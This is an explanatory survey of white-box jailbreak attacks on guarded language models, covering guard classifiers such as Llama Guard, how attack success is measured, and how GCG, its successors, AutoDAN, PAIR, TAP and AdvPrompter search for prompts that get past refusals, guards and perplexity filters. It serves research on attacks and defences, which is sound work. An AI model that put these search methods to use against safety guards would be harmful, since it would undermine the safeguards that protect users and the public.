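# White-box jailbreak attacks on guarded language models: guard bypass and harmful output

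## What is a guarded language model, and what does a white-box attacker have?

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After their initial training on web text, they will often continue a request for a phishing email just as they would a request for a cover letter. Developers therefore train them further to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a separate classifier, called a guard, that screens the model's input, output, or both. A guarded language model has both refusal training and a guard. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model despite these defenses. In a white-box attack, the attacker searching for a jailbreak has the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input.

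### Refusals and guards

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) sorts defences by whether they alter the model. Refusal training alters it. Developers fine-tune the model on safety data and on judgements of which answers are better, until it tends to recognise and decline harmful requests.

Safety training makes a refusal likely but not certain, because the model samples refusals from a probability distribution like any other output. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no attack, to Llama 2-7B, a small open chat model from Meta. In their main benchmark, none of the requests produced an answer that counted as harmful. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at the software's default temperature, half of the requests produced at least one answer that an automated judge scored as harmful,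 though some of the output was incoherent or off topic.

Guards leave the model unchanged. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether enforcement action should follow. Mazeika and colleagues called such filtering the most widely used defence in production.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a good example because its workings are public. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B to classify conversations. The model's input consists of a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction that specifies whose messages to check, the conversation itself and the required output format. Its output begins with the single token "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, the next line lists the categories it violates.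 The original six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The same model screens both inputs and outputs, and only the instruction changes, specifying the user's messages for input screening and the agent's for output screening. The training data came from a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by Meta's in-house red team, a quarter of which were held back for evaluation.

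An attacker will care that the guard's verdict comes with a score, the probability of the first token, and that Meta published the weights that produce it. Meta has since built larger versions. NVIDIA describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter classifier that handles images as well as text.

### One request through the pipeline

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for a phishing email among its test cases. When a user sends this request to a guarded model, the input guard checks it first. If the guard labels it unsafe, the service returns a stock refusal and the target model (the model from which the attacker wants the answer) never runs. If the guard labels it safe, the target model receives it and either refuses or answers. The output guard then checks the target model's response and either passes it to the user or replaces it with the stock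 refusal.

So the request can fail at the input guard, at the target model or at the output guard. It can also get through all of them and still fail, if what reaches the user is a refusal, a digression or an email too garbled to fool anyone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, turn this into a formal condition. Write P for the prompt, G for the harmful goal and M(P) for the target model's answer. Let In and Out be the two guards, each returning 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", and let Judge return 1 if an answer fulfils the goal. The attack succeeds only if all of these hold:

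In(P) = 0, Out(M(P)) = 0, Judge(G, M(P)) = 1.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of jailbreak guardrails, gives the versions for systems with a single guard, which omit either the Out term or the In term. Every version keeps the Judge term. The judge is the person or model that decides afterwards whether the answer was harmful, and it is not part of the deployed system. Its errors are a separate topic.

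### Three rates

Each published success figure counts some part of that condition. Three rates cover most of what researchers report.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Guard bypass rate | Attack prompts that the guard does not block, whatever the target model then says | All attack prompts |
| Undefended success rate | Behaviours for which the target model, with no guard, gives an answer judged harmful | All behaviours tested |
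| End-to-end success rate | Behaviours for which a harmful answer passes every guard and reaches the user | All behaviours tested |

A behaviour here is one harmful request in a benchmark, such as the phishing email.

Papers use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Xin and colleagues use it for the undefended figure, measured with no filter in place. Wang and colleagues use it for the end-to-end figure, which counts attacks that both get past the guard and draw a harmful response. Comparing the two papers' rates therefore means comparing a bare model with a guarded one.

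Papers also measure guard bypass differently. Xin and colleagues calculate their "pass rate" by dividing the number of cases that neither the input filter nor the output filter flags by the number of harmful goals. In the "Pass Guardrail Rate" of Wang and colleagues, an input guard fails when it classifies a malicious request as benign, and an output guard fails when it misses harmful content in the response. A bypass rate is nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader knows which text the guard screened.

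Xin and colleagues also state the full condition for success but define no metric for the share of goals that meet it. Their metrics are the undefended success rate, the detection rate at each stage, the pass rate and the usual counts of classifier errors. Readers cannot calculate the missing share by multiplying the pass rate by the undefended success rate, because the prompts that get past a guard may not be the ones that draw harmful text.

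The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues write out the common definition, which counts a behaviour as a success if any of up to K responses satisfies the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts raise that chance to about 60%, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Real attempts are rarely independent, but the effect still occurs in practice. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a fixed fictional template when the rewriting search could draw up to 25 responses per request and the template one. With at most five responses each, the rewriting attack's rate was 50 points lower than the template's. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five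 separate searches to one, so the response limit alone may not account for the full difference. Mazeika and colleagues instead average over individual test prompts and assume that the target model always picks its most probable next token, so that each prompt has one fixed answer.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 272 studies of prompt security in *SoK*, sensibly conclude that a success rate describes the whole combination of model, attack, defence, request sample and judge, not the attack alone.

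### The request sets

The denominator in most of these studies comes from one of a few public collections, or from a mixture of them.

- AdvBench, from 2023, is the oldest of those that matter here. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) describes it as 520 strings that range from profanity and threats to misinformation and cybercrime.
- HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual. The 200 "standard" ones are short self-contained requests; the other textual ones ask for copyrighted material or come with a passage of context.
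- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics.
- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, consists of 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, each specific enough that a grader can check the answer against known facts.
- ClearHarm, by Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, is a set of 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code.

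The sets differ in quality. Souly and colleagues point out that a language model generated AdvBench and that 24 of its 520 entries ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic gains almost five percentage points. Hollinsworth and colleagues built ClearHarm because many older requests are dual-use, meaning that slight rewording turns them into questions a model may properly answer. This inflates the scores of attacks that work by rewording. The sets also overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and StrongREJECT took about a tenth of its prompts from AdvBench. Agreement between results on two of these sets is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

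Half of the behaviours in JailbreakBench are benign, which helps catch defences that score well by refusing everything. Llama-2's apparent robustness comes partly from a general tendency to refuse. Chao and colleagues found that, with no added defence, it refused more than 60% of the benign behaviours, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

A mismatch between the request set and the guard's policy can also inflate the bypass rate. HarmBench includes misinformation and copyright violations, but Llama Guard's original six categories include neither. Such requests may pass without any evasion because the policy doesn't cover them. All of these request sets may also poorly represent what malicious users do. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports a "significant disconnect" between safety evaluations and the behaviour of real adversaries.

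### Who holds which weights

Hong and colleagues define three levels of access to a model. Black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. Gray-box attackers also get limited extra signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens. White-box attackers have the parameters, the architecture and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. These definitions describe access to a single model, but a guarded system contains at least two, and an attacker may have white-box access to only one of them.

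In the narrowest case, the attacker has only the target model's weights. For example, a company might host an open model behind a moderation service that can be accessed only through a remote interface. The attacker can use gradients to find prompts that overcome the model's refusals, but can learn about the guard only by seeing what it blocks.

An attacker with the weights of both the guard and the target model can run the entire pipeline offline. This is realistic with Llama Guard because its "unsafe" probability responds to small changes in the text, so a search can lower that probability while making the target model more likely to comply. An attack optimised with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

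Often the attacker has white-box access to neither the target nor the guard. The attacker then usually builds the prompt on an open stand-in model and sends it to the closed system, hoping that it transfers. Such an attack is white-box towards the stand-in and black-box towards the closed system, and Chao and colleagues label it separately on their leaderboard. An attacker can also have white-box access to only one of the two models. For example, if an operator puts an unmodified Llama Guard around a closed model, the attacker has an exact copy of the guard and needs a stand-in only for the target.

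### The fine-tuning objection

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and doesn't have to run a guard on their own computer, so why would they bother with a jailbreak?

For a person who just wants harmful text from an open model, the complaint is correct. Hong and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning and disabling safety mechanisms as white-box attacks, alongside prompt optimisation. Souly and colleagues needed harmful answers to test automated judges, but in a preliminary check few of their 17 jailbreak methods worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2-70B. So they added Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B trained to remove its safety fine-tuning, which often gave high-quality harmful answers. They also found that jailbreaks which get round refusals tend to make a model less capable, so someone who has the weights and chooses a prompt attack is likely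 to do more work for a worse answer. A high white-box success rate on a model that anyone can download is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the download makes possible.

White-box attack results give some evidence of how robust the defences are. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a supremum, the highest probability of a harmful answer that any possible prompt can achieve. Nobody can compute that value because the space of prompts is far too large. Each successful attack gives a lower bound on it, and a better search can give a tighter bound. Chao and colleagues note that prompts built on an undefended model and replayed against a defended one also give only a lower bound on worst-case success, so a low score may mean a strong defence or a weak test. Access to the weights of both target and guard allows a more demanding test but does not guarantee one. In Chao and colleagues'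 evaluation, a gradient-based attack had a 3% success rate on Llama-2, while a random search that used token probabilities and a hand-tuned template had a 90% success rate. Defenders can also use strong attacks, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they used automated attacks during training to make a model's refusals harder to break.

The other use is studying transfer to systems that other people run. A customer of a hosted model cannot fine-tune it or switch off its guard, so they can attack it only through the prompt, which they can prepare on an open stand-in. How well these prompts transfer varies widely. Chao and colleagues built prompts with a gradient-based attack on Vicuna, where 80% succeeded, and sent them to two closed OpenAI models of the time. The success rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Neither test included a separate guard, and both models are now old, so these rates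 don't predict results on a current service. The gap between the two rates is reason enough to measure transfer separately for each system.

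## How do gradient-based attacks search for a prompt, and where does the search fail?

Most gradient-based attacks are variants of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, called the suffix. It then changes the suffix one token at a time, searching for a version that makes the target model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

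### The objective

The search needs a number to push down. Ideally that number would reflect the total probability of all harmful answers, but there are far too many possible answers for anyone to add up. GCG uses a stand-in, the probability of one fixed opening that agrees to help and restates the request. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y₁, …, y_H for the tokens of the opening. The loss is

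L(s) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

A loss of 0 means the model is certain to open this way, a loss of 0.7 means roughly an even chance, and a loss of 4 means about a 2% chance. Computing the loss takes one pass through the model, without generating an answer or running a judge, which matters because the search computes it many thousands of times.

Zou and colleagues targeted an opening that repeats the request because an answer that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way. They considered targeting a complete harmful text, but that would tie the search to one answer when the model might be more likely to produce many others, and the resulting suffix would serve only one request. They also considered targeting just the first word, but this is too loose a target, since a suffix telling the model to ignore the question and tell a joke would also produce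 an agreeable first word. Repeating the request in the opening avoids both problems. It also lets the attacker add up the losses for many requests and search for a single "universal" suffix that works on all of them.

### From gradients to tokens

An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but a token can't be changed slightly. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector to lower the loss. But almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a token, and an attacker who sends text can only send tokens. The attacker can optimise the vectors freely and then convert them into tokens, but the conversion can lose much of the improvement. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call this the "projection gap". When Zou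 and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B output exact harmful strings, two earlier continuous methods never succeeded on either model, while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57% of the strings respectively.

GCG works with real tokens throughout. Testing every possible replacement would cost too much: with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 320,000 single-token replacements. So GCG first uses the gradient to estimate what each replacement would do. If eᵢ is the embedding of the token now at position i, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at that point and e_v is the embedding of a candidate token v, then the predicted change in loss is

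ΔL ≈ gᵢ · (e_v − eᵢ).

A single backward pass through the model gives these predictions for every token at every position. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens at each position, draws a random batch of replacements from the shortlists, and runs the model on each replacement to get its true loss. It then puts the replacement with the lowest loss into the suffix and repeats the process.

None of these components was new. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) trace the use of gradients to swap tokens to HotFlip, a 2018 method. AutoPrompt, the method most similar to GCG, chooses one position before it tests replacements, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions. With the same number of model runs per step as GCG, AutoPrompt elicited only 25% of the exact strings from Vicuna and 3% from Llama-2. Zou and colleagues also built one suffix per model on 25 harmful behaviours and tested it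 on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2, counting any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success.

### A worked example

The gradient gives a linear estimate of a loss that is actually curved. In an invented example, the current loss is 4.0, and three candidate tokens, A, B and C, lie at distances of 3.5, 2 and 1 from the current token in the downhill direction given by the gradient. The true loss at distance d is 4 − d + 0.3d². The slope at the current token is −1, so the linear estimate is 4 − d.

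| Candidate | Distance | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The gradient ranks A first, but A lowers the probability of the agreeing opening from 1.8% to about 1.5%. B, ranked second, raises it to about 4%. A search that used only this ranking would pick A, while GCG computes the true loss for all three candidates and picks B. The gradient's prediction omits the term 0.3d², which grows with the square of the distance, so its error is largest for the long jumps that it ranks highest.

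### When the gradient misleads

Real searches have the same problem. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compared the predicted order of shortlisted replacements with the order of their true losses and measured an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect.

The gradient may still produce a good shortlist of tokens, even if it cannot rank them. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that replacements picked at random consistently did worse on Meta's Llama 3 8B than those picked with a gradient.

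Faster-GCG penalises candidates that lie far from the current token, so it would penalise A most in the example. The penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285. The method also draws more often from the top of the shortlist, and it records the suffixes it has tried because about 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats. On Llama-2, Faster-GCG scored 66.0% with about 32,000 evaluations per behaviour, while GCG needed about 256,000 to reach 65.5%.

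*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related flaw. The predicted change depends on both a step's length and how well it lines up with the gradient, so a long step in a poor direction can outrank a shorter one in a good direction. The attack filters candidates by direction before it considers length.

The search can also waste effort on unpromising token positions. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tracked a GCG run and found that the winning replacements were mostly at positions where the existing token's gradient entry was positive. Its method, MAGIC, searches only those positions and changes several tokens at once. The paper reports a speedup of up to 1.5 times and a rise in success on Llama-2 from 54% to 74%, although its introduction gives 80% instead of 74%.

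### Getting stuck

Even if it ranks candidate replacements perfectly, a search that changes one token at a time can reach a local minimum, a suffix that no single replacement improves. Suppose a suffix has a loss of 3.0. Changing its fourth token gives 3.3, changing its seventh gives 3.4, and changing both gives 1.5. The better suffix is two steps away, and either first step raises the loss. GCG sometimes escapes because it moves to the best candidate in its batch even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix, but these moves aren't directed towards the better region.

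I-GCG, the method in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), can replace several tokens in one step and adapts the number as the search proceeds. It also uses easy-to-hard initialisation, which gives the search on difficult requests a better starting point than an arbitrary string. Its third change is to the objective, which allows a wider choice of target openings.

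Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, question the habit of following a single suffix, arguing that the one with the lowest loss now may not lead to the best one later. They ran several short searches, continued the most promising ones and chose the final suffix from all the end points. With the same total number of search steps, this raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 43.7% to 78.7% for a universal suffix built on 20 HarmBench behaviours and tested on 200.

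Xiao and colleagues also stopped relying on average loss alone to decide which suffixes to keep. Some loss remains even on behaviours that a suffix already elicits, so a search can lower the average by improving on these easy cases while neglecting hard ones. Their selection rule gives extra weight to the behaviours with the highest losses. Success was 55.0% when they used the rule only to choose which searches to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) instead extends the search for a prompt when early attempts fail.

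Continuous methods have also improved since Zou and colleagues' comparison. Cakar and colleagues' Soft-GCG represents each position in the suffix as a weighted blend of tokens and adds random noise to keep the search from settling too early. One token gradually comes to dominate each blend, so less is lost in the final conversion to discrete tokens. They report that Soft-GCG ran 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often, though larger models resisted the attacks they could run within their computing budget.

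### An agreeing opening is not a harmful answer

Even a perfect search would be limited by its objective, because a low loss doesn't guarantee a complete or faithful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 50 highly harmful requests against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2, and labelled the 800 responses by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks on each model failed by that standard. Lower losses led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. In one unfaithful answer, the model agreed to explain how to plant a bomb and then gave gardening advice.

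To check whether the search caused the failures, Zhu and colleagues removed it. They wrote the agreeing opening into the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to driving the loss to zero, and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher, so better token selection cannot fix the remaining failures.

The standard opening can also be one that the model is unlikely to produce. Llama-3, for example, rarely begins an answer with that opening's first word. When Zhu and colleagues substituted a start that Llama-3 uses more often, losses fell and success rose. Their method, AdvPrefix, selects openings that the target model is fairly likely to produce and that lead to complete, faithful answers. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%, and it reached 80% when the search could write the whole prompt instead of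 only a suffix.

Geisler and colleagues changed the goal itself. They look for the suffix that maximises the expected score of the model's answers,

E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(· | x, s),

where R(y) is an automated judge's score for how harmful answer y is. The search collects a few answers and scores each one. It then favours suffixes that make the more harmful answers likelier and the less harmful ones rarer. The technique, REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning. The agreeing opening remains only as one of the sample answers that get the search started.

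The new objective was tested on 200 HarmBench behaviours with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a continuous attack. The table gives success rates with no defence in place.

| Target model | GCG, agreeing opening | GCG, judged harm | PGD, agreeing opening | PGD, judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
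| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG gains should be treated with some caution because the same judge guided the search and scored the results, and such a search can exploit the judge's mistakes. The PGD runs used a different HarmBench judge during the search and still showed most of the gains, though the gain on Llama 2 was small. Geisler and colleagues also found that random replacements selected using the new objective beat ordinary GCG on Llama 3, so the objective mattered more than the gradient on that model, at least.

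The choice of objective can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. Against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 2% of behaviours when its objective was the agreeing opening and on 23% when its objective was judged harm.

TAO-Attack keeps the opening but adds penalties for what follows it. It first penalises refusals. Once the model produces something close to the opening, the attack penalises the model's current continuation, to steer it away from harmless answers. Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid answers such as code that names a dangerous function but implements it safely.

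Cakar and colleagues' attack searches for a suffix that reduces the model's activity along a direction associated with refusal. Earlier research had found this direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, suppressing the direction across all layers and token positions worked better than suppressing it at one point. Suppressing refusal is still a proxy for producing harmful output, since a model that doesn't refuse can give a useless answer.

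### Do the successors beat GCG?

Each of these papers reports an improvement over GCG, but GCG's own score on Llama-2 varies widely between studies. It is 3% in Chao and colleagues' evaluation, about 10% by Zhu and colleagues' hand labels, 32% in Geisler and colleagues' tests, 54% in the MAGIC paper and 84% for Zou and colleagues' universal suffix on new behaviours. The studies differ in their requests, search budgets and standards of success. Ben-Tov and Sharif complain that researchers test each variant in this family of methods under different conditions and often combine a new search with a new objective, so nobody can tell which part helped.

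Some older tests are also too easy. In Xu and colleagues' results on AdvBench, I-GCG and TAO-Attack both score 100% on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, so these results can't be used to rank the two attacks.

The Faster-GCG paper has a more informative comparison, in which Li and colleagues reran the main methods on JailbreakBench with the same reduced budget, using five models released between July 2023 and February 2026. GCG averaged 65.8%, I-GCG 64.8%, TAO-Attack 66.7% and Faster-GCG 69.5%. I-GCG's reputation depends heavily on its Llama-2 results, where it scored 89.6% to GCG's 58.2%. On the other four models it did worse than GCG, by almost 20 points on Qwen3.5-4B, the newest.

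These percentages are average harmfulness grades from two automated judges, not the share of behaviours for which the attack succeeded, and they count only the best of up to ten suffixes for each behaviour. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the competing methods, and its small budget suits a method designed for efficiency. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that I-GCG's improvements carry over to newer models.

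### Unnatural text

GCG's loss takes no account of how the suffix reads, and the result is usually gibberish. A defender can detect this with a language model that measures how predictable the prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a string of unrelated tokens. A filter can block high-perplexity prompts without assessing whether the request is harmful. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing defences easily catch GCG's suffixes because the suffixes have high perplexity.

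The obvious remedy is to search for text that is both effective and fluent, which COLD-Attack (2024) does with continuous optimisation. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) describes this method as "energy-based constrained decoding". It combines its requirements into a single score, the energy, and lowers it with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step.

Requiring fluent prompts leaves the search far fewer candidates, because readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. According to Turbal and colleagues, coherence constraints often prevent an attack from getting the specific response it targets, so success rates against robust models are low. They add that attacks that do stay coherent often change what the request means, so the model may comply fully without answering the attacker's original question. Their own method proposes fluent prompts that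 keep the original meaning. It uses a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. The method does not need the target model's gradients.

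## How do rewriting attacks differ, and what do the model's weights add to them?

A rewriting attack keeps its prompts readable by having a language model write or reword them. The search compares whole phrasings, whereas GCG compares single tokens. The best-known designs differ in how they produce the next phrasing and how much access to the target model they need.

### AutoDAN: breeding prompts

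*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the better ones. It starts from a jailbreak prompt that people wrote by hand and shared online. A language model rewords that prompt many times to produce the first population. The attack changes only the text around the harmful request.

Each prompt J gets a fitness score S(J), the log-probability that the target model begins its answer with an agreeing opening. This is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The fittest prompts go into the next generation unchanged. The search fills the other places by drawing parents at random, with

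P(J is chosen) = exp(S(J)) / Σ exp(S(J′)),

where the sum runs over the candidates for parenthood. Since S is a log-probability, a prompt that makes the opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent. Parents swap sentences, and a language model rewords some of the offspring.

A finer search works on single words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smooths that score over two rounds, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. The attack stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or when it reaches the limit on rounds.

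On Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN's handwritten prompt alone avoided a refusal on 2% of AdvBench requests. A basic genetic search reached 27% when it started from a plain instruction and 42% when it started from the handwritten prompt. Adding rewording by a language model raised this to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%. Much of AutoDAN's success therefore comes from the handwritten prompt and the model that rewords it.

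### PAIR and TAP: revising after each reply

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, replaced the breeding with a conversation. In their method, PAIR, an attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a judge marks the exchange 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and mark, assesses what went wrong and writes a new version. The attacker model sees the whole history, but the target sees each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues got better results from many short conversations than from a few long ones.

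*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns each of these chains into a tree. In every round, the attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model throws out revisions that no longer ask for the original information, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a jailbreak, and the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one revision per round and nothing thrown out.

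Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately against GPT-4 Turbo, on 50 AdvBench requests:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The success rate falls without the off-topic check, even though the target receives more than twice as many prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the limit on how many prompts are kept after each round, since off-topic prompts can fill the entire quota.

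### AdvPrompter: training a model to write the attack

AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all begin a new search for each request. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, do most of the searching beforehand. They train a language model to read a harmful request and write a fluent suffix for it. In the notation used for GCG, with x the request, s the suffix and y the agreeing opening, the training loss is

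L(s) = −Σᵢ (1/i) log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − λ Σⱼ log p₀(sⱼ | x, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁).

The first sum is GCG's loss with extra weight on the first words of the opening, which strongly influence the rest of the answer. In the second sum, p₀ is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the suffix, so the term penalises gibberish. λ sets the weight on fluency.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the suffix-writing model proposes next tokens, and the procedure builds a suffix token by token from those that give a low loss according to the target's probabilities. The model then trains on these suffixes, which improves its next proposals. Once trained, it writes a suffix for a new request without using the target.

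### What each attack needs from the target

| Attack | What it writes | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A suffix of arbitrary tokens | Gradients and token probabilities |
| AutoDAN | The text around the request | Token probabilities, plus replies to know when to stop |
| PAIR and TAP | A new wording of the whole request | Text replies |
| AdvPrompter, in training | A fluent suffix | Token probabilities |
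| AdvPrompter, once trained | A fluent suffix | Nothing until someone sends the prompt |

None of the rewriting attacks uses gradients, and only PAIR and TAP work from text alone. The literature often fails to make these distinctions clear. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 17 attacks, has a single yes-or-no column for black-box access, so AutoDAN and AdvPrompter get the same entry as GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues list AutoDAN among white-box methods that run a "gradient-based search", although its algorithm never computes a gradient. The taxonomy by Hong and colleagues puts genetic search under black-box optimisation, which is right for a version that scores replies but wrong for AutoDAN.

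A different attack from 2023 is also called AutoDAN. It builds a readable suffix token by token and does use gradients. Paulus and colleagues compare their own method with this attack, so their figures for AutoDAN don't apply to the genetic search.

The genetic AutoDAN and AdvPrompter's training are accurately called gray-box, but in practice an attacker may still need the weights. Both methods score an opening by its probability, and the target is unlikely to choose that opening itself. A hosted service that reveals only the few most likely tokens of its own answer may not give this probability, but anyone with downloaded weights can compute it. For PAIR and TAP, the weights add only the convenience of unlimited replies with no provider watching.

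### A graded score for a refused prompt

Suppose an attack has two candidate prompts and the target refuses both. The probability of the agreeing opening is 0.001% with the first prompt and 0.1% with the second. The losses are 11.5 and 6.9, so AutoDAN scores the second prompt as a much better parent. An attacker who sees only text gets two refusals. If the target always picks its most likely token, asking again produces the same two refusals. If it samples its answers, the second prompt would produce the opening about once in a thousand tries.

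PAIR's score of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish these two prompts. TAP's ten-point scale helps with partial answers, but flat refusals will tend to get the same low score, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily. The wording of a refusal can still give the attacker model useful information, such as which part of the request led to the refusal, but a stock refusal contains almost none.

The advantage should be largest on models that refuse often, but published comparisons on Llama-2-7B, the usual example, disagree. Mehrotra and colleagues list success rates of 54% for GCG, 4% for TAP and 0% for PAIR, taking the GCG figure from the PAIR paper. The current version of that paper, by Chao and colleagues, uses JailbreakBench's requests and a stricter judge, and reports 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR. Chu and colleagues ran all the attacks on the same 160 questions and report 58% for AutoDAN, 56% for GCG and 48%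 for PAIR. Even this last comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities, because AutoDAN also starts from a proven human prompt. A clean test would run the same search twice, scoring prompts by probability in one run and by the reply in the other.

A graded score can also be nearly flat. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator puts before the user's message. They concede that their genetic search does poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt, and compare the problem to vanishing gradients, where the signal guiding a search becomes too weak to follow.

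Gradients seem to add less to a search for fluent text than to GCG. Paulus and colleagues argue that they are "not crucial", because the demand for readable text already rules out most tokens and gradients are a poor guide for choosing between discrete tokens. To test this, they modified the gradient-based AutoDAN so that their trained model proposed the candidate tokens instead. The modified attack succeeded at least as often and ran about ten times faster. However, the model had already been trained using that target's probabilities, so the result shows that gradients can be replaced, but with a long training run. GCG has no language model to suggest sensible candidates, so it still needs the gradient to shortlist tokens.

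### When the new wording asks for something else

GCG leaves the request unchanged, but an attacker model that rewords it can change what it asks for. Suppose a target model refuses to give recipes, and the request is for an onion soup recipe. The attacker model first has a food historian ask what cooks put in the pot, in what order and for how long, which still asks for the recipe. When the target refuses, the attacker model has the historian ask how onion soup became popular in Paris. The target writes a full, friendly answer about markets and night workers, with no recipe in it. This counts as a successful attack if success means only that the target didn't refuse.

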